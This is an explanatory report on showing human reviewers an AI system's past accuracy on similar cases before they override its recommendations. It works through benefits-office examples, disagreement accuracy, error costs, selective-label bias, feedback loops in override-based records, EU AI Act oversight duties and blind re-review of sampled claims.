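# Showing reviewers an AI system's past accuracy on similar cases before they override it

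## What the display is and where it enters a review

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends a decision and a person makes it. In a benefits office, for example, software may read a claim for unemployment pay and recommend granting or refusing it, and an official, the reviewer, then makes the final decision. If the reviewer decides against the recommendation, that is an override. Some overrides correct the software's mistakes, but others replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the reviewer often cannot tell at the time which they are doing.

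A track-record display is meant to help a reviewer who is about to override the AI. It shows how often the AI has been right on past cases of the same case type, meaning cases that share features known before the decision. The track record is a count of right and wrong answers, such as 90 right and 10 wrong on 100 past claims of this type.

The problem of relying too much or too little on machines is older than current AI. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people rely on machines, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also mentions paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. Older research calls these failures misuse and disuse, while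 writers on AI advice now mostly call them over-reliance and under-reliance.

### One claim, from arrival to decision

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims of one case type, and each needs a yes or a no. The AI's recommendation is right on 900 of them (90%), and the reviewer, working alone, would be right on 800 (80%). These invented numbers assume that somebody can establish the right answer for every claim (the ground truth), which real offices do for only some claims. In American unemployment insurance, for instance, quality teams audit a random sample of eligibility decisions each quarter (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*).

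Each claim arrives with a file containing the worker's and employer's accounts of why the job ended, along with the wage record. The software assigns the claim a case type using only what the file already contains, then recommends yes or no. The reviewer reads the file and forms a view. If that view matches the recommendation, the reviewer accepts it and the claim is finished without the reviewer seeing the AI's track record. If the two differ and the reviewer presses the override button, the screen shows the AI's track record on that case type. The reviewer then either confirms the override or withdraws it and lets the recommendation stand.

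Nevada has built most of this sequence for unemployment appeals. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), hearings take place over Zoom, and the AI compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law. It then recommends a decision, which an appeals referee verifies. Under the state's plan, as described in TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive unemployment benefits*, a reviewer who agrees signs off. If the reviewer disagrees, staff revise the document and the agency looks into what happened. A track-record display would appear after the reviewer disagrees and before staff revise the document.

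The display would also be part of a process meant to save time. Officials said Nevada's tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it, according to the Associated Press story that Arab Times ran as *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). A referee who disagrees with the tool's draft has to spend some of the time it was supposed to save.

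Laboratory studies usually have people decide before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used this order and then let people revise their decision. A Nevada referee sees the AI's recommendation first and then checks it, so the referee's "own view" may already lean towards the AI's. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices. Both differences matter when applying laboratory results to office reviews.

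### Four outcomes

The recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it. Because the decision is a yes or a no, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision, and overriding a right one always produces a wrong decision. Suppose the reviewer, without any display, overrides 150 of the 1,000 claims:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
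| AI right (900 claims) | 810 right decisions | 90 wrong decisions (under-reliance) |
| AI wrong (100 claims) | 40 wrong decisions (over-reliance) | 60 right decisions |

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. With *g* good overrides and *b* bad ones, the office makes 900 − *b* + *g* right decisions, here 900 − 90 + 60 = 870. That is more than the reviewer alone would get right (800) but fewer than the AI alone (900). Overrides raise the total only when more than half of them correct a wrong recommendation, so later measurement needs both override precision (60 of 150 here) and the error catch rate (60 of 100).

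Researchers define over-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person was right at first but changed their mind after receiving wrong advice. This report uses a broader definition that also includes a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, ten judge reliance by the final decision alone, ten also consider the person's first judgement, and two consider whether the AI's influence helps or harms.

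Some of the 40 uncorrected errors in the table will be claims on which the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake. Reviewers don't try to override the AI on those claims, so a display that appears only on an attempted override never appears.

### Overall accuracy, confidence and explanations

A track record on similar cases is easy to confuse with other information an AI system can display, such as its overall accuracy. If undisputed layoffs make up three-quarters of claims and contested resignations make up the rest, a system that is right on 96% of the layoffs and 72% of the resignations has an overall accuracy of 90%. That figure would overstate the system's accuracy for a reviewer about to override it on a contested resignation.

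Published figures tend to be overall accuracy rates. Nevada's contract with Google required a 90 percent success rate, with state workers judging whether each decision was correct, The Nevada Independent reported. Reviewers also need to know what a figure counts. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a tool with a correct prediction rate of 87%, according to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*. The tool matches the medical condition that a claimant enters to the closest entry on a central list. An agent then decides on eligibility, so the 87% doesn't measure how often eligibility decisions are correct. The tool's first version, used from 2020 to 2024, had a rate of 35%, so a record that combined the two versions would not show the accuracy of either.

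Confidence is a number that the model produces about a single case, usually a probability between 0 and 1 attached to its answer. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 80 studies, class confidence as information about a prediction and accuracy as information about the model. They warn that some deep learning models are prone to overconfidence. A track record is based on checked outcomes, so a model's overconfidence cannot inflate it. But it is less specific than confidence, which can differ between two contested resignations on the same morning while the track record is the same for both. A track record can also be wrong. Lai and colleagues point out that developers usually estimate accuracy on data held back from training, and that performance can shift once the system is used on real cases.

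An explanation gives reasons for a recommendation. It may list the facts that weighed most, show similar past cases, or state what would have had to be different for the answer to change. A reviewer can check these reasons against the file and may find that one is false. In tests on old appeals, for example, Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong state law, an error that a referee can spot in a written ruling. A track record gives no reasons and indicates only how much weight the recommendation deserves before anyone examines its merits.

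These kinds of information can also affect people differently. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw explanations written by a language model and others saw the AI's predicted probabilities. With explanations, people agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. With probabilities, the rates were 75.8% and 37.5%. The group shown probabilities caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the forms of support. In the benefits office, with 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, that would be a poor tradeoff, because each percentage point of lost agreement would mean nine more claims decided wrongly, while each point of extra recovery would mean only one more decided correctly.

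The comparison is loose because participants without AI help scored only 24.6% on the task, far below the imagined reviewer's 80%, and neither group saw a record of the AI's accuracy by case type. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

### What the display might do, for better and worse

Designers hope the display will lead to fewer bad overrides and more good ones. Lee and See's terms for describing trust help explain why an accuracy figure for each case type might achieve this where an overall figure would not. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. It has good resolution when it rises and falls with differences in the machine's capability, and it is specific when it applies to a particular function rather than the whole machine. A reviewer who sees that the AI was 96% accurate on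 one kind of claim and 72% on another has reason to trust it more on the first.

Within one case type, though, the figure is the same for every claim, so it cannot separate the 60 good overrides from the 90 bad ones. The reviewer has to do that, presumably by dropping overrides based on a hunch and keeping those based on something in the file. The 90% figure may also be the wrong one to show, because the AI's accuracy over all claims may differ from its accuracy on claims where the reviewer disagrees with it (its disagreement accuracy).

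A display that appears only after the reviewer has moved to override also has a limited effect, because the reviewer can then only confirm or withdraw the override. The display cannot prompt a new override on that claim, so it can increase good overrides only indirectly. A poor record may persuade a reviewer to confirm an override they would otherwise have withdrawn, or reviewers may learn over the months where the AI is weak and check those cases more closely.

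If the display works as intended, bad overrides in the example might fall from 90 to 40 and good ones rise from 60 to 70. That gives 930 right decisions, more than the AI or the reviewer could make alone. But reviewers may read "90%" as an instruction to defer to the AI. If they withdraw two-thirds of their overrides regardless of merit, 30 bad and 20 good ones remain, and the office makes 890 right decisions.

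That is 20 more than before the display, even though the number of uncorrected AI errors has doubled from 40 to 80, so the failure is hard to see. If reviewers withdrew every override, the total would reach 900 and the review would contribute nothing. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about highly accurate systems, where people who follow every suggestion may score well but are merely complying. An office that cares only about the total might accept this, but one that keeps a human reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes cannot. In its own risk assessment, the DWP raised the possibility that its matching tool would make the agent's decision less meaningful, and its answer was to train staff to check the result.

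We can't tell whether a display will help or hurt decisions from its designers' good intentions or its users' satisfaction. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an AI tool that drafted follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims. Staff rated the tool highly, and results with it were much better than the historical record. But compared with a control group handling the same kind of cases without AI, it improved neither quality nor speed. The tool did not recommend whether to approve a claim, so the trial did not test a track-record display, but it is a reason to be wary of judging such a display by how much reviewers like it.

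### What EU law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires both accuracy information and the power to override for the systems it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions for use that state the system's level of accuracy, the metrics behind it, and foreseeable circumstances that could change it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover performance for specific persons or groups. The provider, who supplies the system, gives these instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The article does not require the deployer to put this information on a reviewer's screen, and a group of persons is not the same as a case type such as contested resignations.

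Under Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. The article has no matching clause on under-reliance. A track record by case type is one plausible way to convey limitations, though the article does not prescribe it. If a display in practice led reviewers to abandon nearly every override, they would keep the formal power to override, but the display would still be hard to reconcile with the clause on automation bias.

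As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public benefits office already running a high-risk system could therefore have until that date if it does not significantly change the design.

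## Deciding which accuracy figure bears on an override

A track record covers every past claim of a case type, but reviewers override the AI only when they disagree with it. The relevant figure is therefore the AI's disagreement accuracy, meaning how often it was right when reviewers disagreed with it. This can be much lower than its accuracy on the whole case type.

### From overall accuracy to disagreement accuracy

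In the example of 1,000 claims, the AI is right on 90% and the reviewer, judging alone, is right on 80%. We assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer is as likely to err on a claim the AI got wrong as on any other. The reviewer then gets 180 (20%) of the AI's 900 correct claims wrong, and 80 (80%) of its 100 incorrect claims right. Because a claim can only end in a yes or a no, these 260 claims are all the disagreements. The AI is right in 180 of them (69%), and an override would be right in the other 80 (31%).

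With *a* for the AI's accuracy and *h* for the reviewer's, the same reasoning gives:

P(AI right | disagreement) = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

The calculation excludes the 740 claims on which the reviewers and the AI agree. These claims account for most of the AI's 90% accuracy, but no one tries to override the AI on them.

The calculation is shorter with odds. The AI's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the reviewer's are 4 to 1, so in a disagreement the odds favour the AI by 9/4, or 2.25 to 1. If the two are equally accurate, the odds are even, whether both are right 60% of the time or 95%. The AI's track record therefore means little to a reviewer who has no idea of their own accuracy on the same case type. If the AI were right on only 70% of these claims, the same reviewer would be right in 63% of disagreements. The reviewer might still take a displayed "70%" as a reason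 to defer, although most of their overrides would be correct.

These figures are consistent with the earlier table, in which 40% of the 150 overrides were right. A reviewer who disagrees on 260 claims may reconsider and drop 110 of those disagreements, 90 of them mistaken and 20 sound. That leaves 60 good overrides and 90 bad ones. Override precision can be higher than 31% if the reviewer is good at choosing which disagreements to pursue.

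An AI system's overall accuracy can be far from its accuracy in the cases where it disagrees with a reviewer. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026) compared fracture-detection software with radiologists' reports at one centre. Radiologists reported 1,174 cases without the software in November 2023, and the researchers later ran it on the same images. Judged against a specialist's reading, the software was right on 90.7% of cases and the radiologists on 92.4%. They disagreed on 182 cases, and the totals imply that the software was right in 81 of these, or 45%. A radiologist shown only the overall figure of 91% would have had a poor idea of who was usually right when the two disagreed.

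The AI's accuracy in disagreements also depends on the reviewer. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from the same 500 women. The AI was right in 174 of the 319 readings (55%) where it differed from a consultant, and in 560 of the 838 (67%) where it differed from a junior resident. A single figure pooled across all reviewers will understate how often the best reviewers' overrides are right.

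### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes

Assuming that the reviewer's and the AI's errors are independent is convenient but often wrong, because both read the same file and a convincing but false letter from an employer may mislead both. Suppose both are wrong on 6% of claims, instead of the 2% expected under independence. The reviewer would then be right on only 40 of the 100 claims the AI gets wrong, and the AI would be right on 140 of the 200 the reviewer gets wrong. They would disagree on 180 claims, fewer than before, and the AI would be right on 140 of those, or 78%.

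If *c* is the share of cases on which both are wrong, the formula becomes:

P(AI right | disagreement) = (1 − *h* − *c*) / [(1 − *h* − *c*) + (1 − *a* − *c*)]

The more errors the AI and the reviewer share, the more often the more accurate of the two is right when they disagree. With the 70% AI, raising the share of claims both get wrong from 6% to 12% would raise the share of correct overrides from 63% to 69%. The 90% AI could be right in anywhere from 67% of disagreements, if the two never make the same mistake, to 100%, if the reviewer repeats every error the AI makes. An office can't tell where it falls in that range from the two overall accuracy figures alone. It has to count how often the AI was right in past disagreements where the correct answer has been established.

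*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people disagreed with an AI and how often the AI was right, using ten datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People's first judgement differed from the AI's in about a third of cases (21% of all cases where the AI was right and 13% where it was wrong). The AI was therefore right in about 62% of disagreements, compared with 77% of cases overall.

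The same data suggest that cases an AI gets wrong are hard for many people too. Berger and colleagues used judgements that people had made without AI help to simulate a second person, who broke each tie between the first person and the AI. This second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, and still did so 53% of the time when it was wrong and the first person was right.

People were also poor at choosing which disagreements to pursue. They kept their own view in 80% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of those where it was right. By those figures, about 43% of the views they kept were correct, compared with 38% if they had never changed their minds. As in most laboratory studies, these people answered before seeing the AI's advice. But if office reviewers are also this poor at sorting their disagreements, the starting odds that the reviewer is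 right matter a great deal.

### What a mistake costs

So far all mistakes have counted equally. If the reviewer in the independent-error example confirmed all 260 possible overrides, they would correct 80 wrong AI recommendations and overturn 180 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed AI error is more than 180/80, or 2.25, times as harmful as a wrong override. With the 6% overlap, the threshold rises to 140/40, or 3.5. In general, if a missed error is *r* times as harmful as a wrong override, an override is worthwhile when its chance of being right exceeds 1/(1 + *r*).

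In a benefits office, *r* depends on whether the AI recommended refusal or payment. Suppose the office judges that wrongly refusing a worker is three times as bad as wrongly paying one. If the AI recommends refusal and the reviewer wants to pay, the missed error would be a wrongful refusal, so *r* is 3 and the override needs only a 25% chance of being right. If the AI recommends payment and the reviewer wants to refuse, *r* is one-third and the override needs a 75% chance. A 31% chance is therefore enough to override a refusal but far too low to override a payment.

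Few offices will have agreed on how bad a wrong override is compared with wrongly accepting the AI's answer, so reviewers may each be applying their own ratio, which an accuracy display can't supply. An office that shows reviewers "the AI is right in 69% of disagreements" without settling that ratio encourages them to use 50% as the threshold for overriding, which is correct only when both mistakes are equally bad.

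### Separate figures for "yes" and "no"

The AI's chance of being right also differs between its yes and no recommendations, because one answer is usually more common. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 claims deserve a yes and 300 a no. Suppose also that the AI is right on 90% of each group and the reviewer on 80%, with independent errors. The AI will recommend yes on 660 claims, of which 630 are good and 30 are bad. It will recommend no on 340, of which 70 are good.

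| AI's recommendation | Claims | AI right | Reviewer disagrees | AI right in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 660 | 630 (95%) | 150 | 126 (84%) |
| No | 340 | 270 (79%) | 110 | 54 (49%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 260 | 180 (69%) |

The AI recognises both kinds of claim equally well, yet overriding a refusal is right about half the time and overriding a payment only 16% of the time. Showing the combined accuracy of 69% would discourage reviewers from overriding refusals, the overrides most likely to help. The cost ratio above strengthens the case for splitting the figure, because overrides of refusals are right far more often than the 25% needed to justify them, while overrides of payments fall far short of the 75% they need.

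Base rates can be much more lopsided than this. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of software that looks for bleeding in the skull, estimates that 40% to 50% of alerts are false where bleeds are uncommon, while more than 94% of negative results are correct at every prevalence in the analysis. The same software would have a different record in a ward where more patients have bleeds, even if its ability to detect them were unchanged.

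The balance between misses and false alarms also matters. Counts from the November fracture data of Gurabi and colleagues imply that the software was right in 63 of 93 cases (68%) when it flagged a fracture and the radiologist had reported none, but in only 18 of 89 (20%) when the radiologist had reported a fracture and it had found none. About half the cases were fractures, so an uneven base rate can't explain the gap. Both the software and the radiologists missed more fractures than they falsely reported, so whichever reported one was usually right. The split was nearly the same for the consultants studied by Goh and colleagues, where the AI was right in 157 of 236 disagreements (67%) when it had flagged cancer and in 17 of 83 (20%) when it had not. Half of those mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so a clinic could not display these percentages as its own accuracy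 figures.

Reviewers already treat an AI system's positive and negative results differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the use of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs at an academic health system. Radiologists rejected 15.9% of its positive results and 2.8% of its negative ones. Because only about one scan in ten was positive, the two kinds of override were about equally common, at 1.7% and 1.6% of all scans. A single disagreement rate would have combined them in nearly equal parts. The researchers had no independent diagnosis for most scans, so they couldn't determine which overrides were right.

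The reluctance may have to do with what the answer means for the person concerned. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people departed further from an AI's verdict when the AI judged a statement deceptive than when it judged one truthful. Refusing someone benefits for misconduct is also a kind of accusation, although the participants in that experiment were not deciding benefit claims.

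*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* provides the best evidence that the pattern of a model's errors affects reliance separately from the amount of error. Its 46 lay participants diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue, with advice from two models. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mainly on dengue cases, which tilts a model towards diagnosing dengue. They then picked 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so that both were right half the time. Participants gave an answer, saw the advice and could then revise their answer.

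Participants who were wrong at first switched to the balanced model's correct answer 55% of the time on average, but to the dengue-heavy model's correct answer only 12% of the time. They were better at resisting the dengue-heavy model's bad advice, keeping a correct first answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced model. The researchers think people noticed the bias towards dengue and some stopped relying on the model altogether, even when it was right. Even so, participants' own first answers drifted towards dengue over the trials with that model.

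A display of overall accuracy would have shown 50% for both models. A figure for each recommended disease might have helped people discount "dengue" recommendations while still considering "cold" ones, but the study did not test that. The study also used laypeople and invented patients, and an AI that is wrong half the time poorly represents one an office would deploy.

Splitting the record makes the percentages less reliable, because each is based on fewer cases. In the example, the 260 disagreements become groups of 150 and 110.

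### Information the AI never had

Even a high accuracy figure is only an average over past cases, and a reviewer may know something about the current one that the AI didn't. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a claim that involves a contested resignation. The reviewer telephones a former supervisor, who confirms that the company told the worker to resign or be dismissed. The call isn't in the file, so the recommendation wasn't based on it.

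Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much such a call should count. Before the call, the odds are 2.25 to 1 against the reviewer, assuming that this figure comes from disagreements over the file alone. If a confirmation like this is ten times as likely when the claim is good as when it is bad, the odds become 10 to 2.25 in the reviewer's favour, an 82% chance that the override is right. The override is more likely right than wrong only if the new evidence is more than 2.25 times as likely under the reviewer's view as under the AI's. Rereading the employer's letter would not meet that threshold, because the AI had the letter too and its record already reflects how well it reads such letters.

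A record will often mix the two kinds of disagreement. For example, if reviewers had outside information in 40 of the 260 disagreements and were right in 34 of those, they would have been right in only 46 of the other 220, or 21%. The single figure of 31% is well below the reviewers' chance of being right when they have outside information, and above it when they don't. An office could separate the two kinds by asking reviewers to name any source outside the file when they override, and counting those cases separately.

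Research on courts offers some evidence that people can use information an algorithm lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. To find out why, the researchers collected further details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. But the review also covers work on sentencing in which race, age, marital status and employment predicted departures from the algorithm's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. A reviewer's sense of knowing the case may be prejudice or overconfidence, so a named source that others can check is a better justification for an override than an impression.

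People don't reliably know when their extra information is worth more than an algorithm's advice. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, summarises research by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which found that people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

### How 227 radiologists combined their own view with the AI's

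In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured what outside information is worth and how well professionals combine it with AI output. They recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Every radiologist saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the image, so it did not have the history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

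The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists saw different patients under each of the four experimental conditions. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between repeats so that their memories would fade. The last 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. To set the right answer, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists and counted a medical condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. They acknowledge that this expert consensus may differ from the truth.

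The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not significantly improve their assessments on average. Seeing the clinical history did, bringing their assessments 4.0% closer to the experts' answer. The radiologists did take the AI into account, as their estimates moved 18.3% closer to its predictions when they could see them. But the predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others, and these effects cancelled out. Assessments improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also improved when the radiologist had been unsure and got worse when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there.

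Someone who follows Bayes' rule and understands the AI can't do worse on average with more information, so the researchers looked for the mistakes behind the result. They fitted a model in which the radiologist's final odds combine their own assessment and the evidence in the AI's prediction, each with a weight. Correct updating gives both a weight of 1 and counts the AI's evidence only to the extent that it adds to what the radiologist already knew. In the best-fitting version, the radiologists gave their own assessment a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26.

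In that version, the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as entirely separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. This second mistake explains the harm. Underweighting the AI wastes good advice, but in the model it never makes a decision worse than having no advice, whereas ignoring the overlap can push a judgement in the wrong direction. For a rare condition, an AI probability of 30% may sound alarming, but it should reassure a radiologist who has already seen the same shadow and thought the condition more likely than that. When the AI's prediction fell between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although correct updating would have lowered them.

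Those weights suggest why a reviewer in the benefits example might override an AI with a good record. Suppose yes and no are equally common and errors are independent. The reviewer's view starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, and the AI's disagreement should divide them by 9, leaving a 31% chance that the reviewer is right. With weights of 0.88 and 0.26, the reviewer would estimate that chance at about 66% and override. This calculation is only illustrative, because the weights come from radiologists responding to probabilities on a screen, and they varied from one radiologist to another. On average, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

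Before the experiment, the researchers gave every participant measures of the AI's performance on various conditions, a comparison with radiologists and fifty example cases. The radiologists therefore made these mistakes despite having accuracy information, though they received it in training and not while making each decision. Showing disagreement accuracy would mean reviewers didn't have to combine the AI's accuracy with their own, which the radiologists did badly. Agarwal and colleagues did not test such a figure, and reviewers could still give it too little weight.

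## Building a track record that can be trusted

Whichever accuracy figure an office shows, someone has to define the case types, find the right answers for past claims, count how often the AI's recommendations were right and wrong, work out how uncertain the result is, and keep it up to date. Finding the right answers is the hardest step, because an office rarely learns them for all its claims, and the claims it does learn about are not a fair sample.

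### Defining case types

The office can define case types by facts it knows before the reviewer decides, such as the worker's reason for leaving, whether the employer disputes it, and which answer the AI recommends. "Fraudulent claims" would not work as a type, because the office discovers fraud later, if at all. The office should also settle the definitions before anyone looks at the AI's results. Otherwise staff may group together cases the AI got wrong by chance and mistake those errors for a weakness.

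An accuracy figure for a broad type of case can hide topics on which the system is less accurate. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), a test of language models on quantum field theory, reports an average score of 85.3% for the older model Claude Opus 4.6. Its scores by topic range from 66.7% on renormalisation to 100% on non-Abelian theories. A physicist who knew only the average would trust the model's answers on renormalisation too much.

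But the 66.7% may also be misleading. Models' scores on that topic differ by multiples of about 17 points, which suggests that it had only six questions and that Opus 4.6 got four right. If so, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 90%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.) The model's true accuracy on renormalisation could easily be as high as its average.

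A benefits office would face the same problem with larger numbers. Suppose it has checked 50 contested resignations in which the worker cites ill health, and the AI was right on 46, or 92%. The 95% interval is about 81% to 97%, so the AI could be clearly worse or clearly better on these claims than its overall 90%. If the AI were right on 460 out of 500, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 89% to 94%.

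It therefore makes sense to start with a few case types, such as layoffs, contested resignations and dismissals for misconduct, and to split one only when there are enough checked claims for both parts.

### Finding the right answer

An office that waits for events to show whether the AI was right will usually find out for only some decisions. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that whether an outcome becomes known depends on an earlier decision, so the known outcomes come from a non-random part of the population. Medical researchers have long called this verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test to only some patients, and the accuracy they measure on those patients may not hold for the rest.

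*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the standard example, bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one learns what the defendant would have done if released. Child protection has a similar gap. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites figures for 2018, when American agencies received 4.3 million referrals about possible child abuse or neglect. The agencies investigated 56% of the referrals and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those. They did not investigate the other 44%, so the data can't show how often screeners were right to dismiss a referral.

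In a benefits office, appeals create the gap because workers who are paid have no reason to appeal. In the example of 1,000 claims, the AI recommends refusing 340 and is right on 270 of those. Suppose the office follows every recommendation, every refused worker appeals, no employer contests a payment, and appeals always reach the right answer. The office would then know the right answer for only those 340 claims, and its record would show the AI as 79% accurate, although the AI is right on 90% of all claims.

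*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist but stay hidden and outcomes that never occur. Most benefits claims are of the first kind. A paid claim that nobody appealed still has a legally correct answer, which an expert can work out from the file. The second kind includes what a detained defendant would have done if released, which nobody can look up.

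Another option is to train a second model on the known outcomes and use it to estimate the missing ones. This is risky when the original decision-maker knew something that was never recorded in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this problem. For example, two claims may look identical on paper, but a reviewer refused one because of something said in a telephone call. The other claim's outcome is then a poor guide to how the refused claim would have turned out.

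### Why overrides are a bad count of mistakes

A track record that treats the reviewer's final decision as the right answer measures how often reviewers agree with the AI, not how often the AI is right. It is easy to compile and covers every claim, but it counts every accepted recommendation as right and every override as an AI mistake. In the earlier example, where reviewers overrode the AI on 150 of 1,000 claims, the record would show 85% accuracy. It would count 90 right recommendations as mistakes and 40 wrong ones as successes.

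Suppose instead that reviewers override 100 of the 1,000 claims. The record reads 90%, which is correct, but only because the number of overrides happens to equal the number of AI errors. The office now introduces the display, and overrides fall to 60. The record rises to 94%, although the AI has not changed and still gets 100 claims wrong. The next update puts 94% on the screen, which gives reviewers another reason to hold back. If every update cut overrides by the same 40%, the record would drift like this:

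| | Overrides per 1,000 claims | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the display | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| After it appears | 60 | 94% | 90% |
| After one update | 36 | 96% | 90% |
| After two updates | 22 | 98% | 90% |

The loop can also run the other way. If overrides jump to 200 after a newspaper reports a scandal about wrongful refusals, the recorded accuracy falls to 80%, which encourages reviewers to override even more.

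*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a related loop in settings such as lending. A lender publishes a model, accepts applicants whose score passes a threshold, and learns only whether those applicants repay. Using only the accepted applicants is naive, because the model has already selected them. In an office that counts overrides, the reviewers select the cases, and the displayed figure influences which ones they select.

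Child-welfare screeners raised a similar worry about a design that resembles a track record. Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The model scores each referral from 1 to 20 by how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. One of the team's prototype screens showed a timeline of events in similar past cases, including referrals, investigations and removals. The designers hoped that showing the model's past performance would build trust.

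The screeners thought that a display of similar past cases could lead to poor decisions. Their practice discourages deciding a case by comparing it with past ones that seem similar, because this can produce biases or self-fulfilling prophecies. The designers left the display out of the decision-making tool and their formal user study. County officials suggested using it after decisions instead, to investigate unusual predictions and evaluate the model.

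Showing screeners the outcomes of similar past cases could create a self-fulfilling prophecy. A screener who learns that similar children were removed from home may send a family for investigation, which makes a removal more likely. That case then joins the history that the next screener sees. An AI's track record carries the same risk if it treats the agency's own decisions as the right answers. The risk is smaller if independent experts have checked the track record, because it then measures the AI's mistakes rather than what happened to other families.

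The screeners had a more practical complaint about another screen, which showed what share of children with a given score had been removed. They said it was too much to take in during a decision but might be useful in training. Teams there spent five to ten minutes on a case. In the later user study, 13 screeners rated that screen helpful in 20.5% of their case analyses, compared with 91.8% for the screen that explained the current score. A track record reduced to one figure would be easier to take in, but the study did not include one.

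### Blind re-review of a random sample

The office can build a more reliable record by re-checking a random sample of past claims, including those where the reviewer accepted the AI's recommendation. Two experienced reviewers read each file separately, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original decision, and a third settles any disagreement. The office then compares their answer with the AI's.

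If the checkers saw the AI's answer first, they might lean towards it, and any AI mistake they copied would be counted as a correct answer. The file should also contain anything the original reviewer learned elsewhere, such as what a former supervisor said in a call. Without this information, the checkers may reject an override that was right.

The office can check a larger share of the overrides than of the acceptances, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. In the example with 150 overrides, suppose it checks one override in three and one acceptance in five:

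| | All claims | Checked | AI right among those checked | Each counts for | Estimated AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 150 | 50 | 30 | 3 claims | 90 |
| Acceptances | 850 | 170 | 162 | 5 claims | 810 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 192 | | 900 (90%) |

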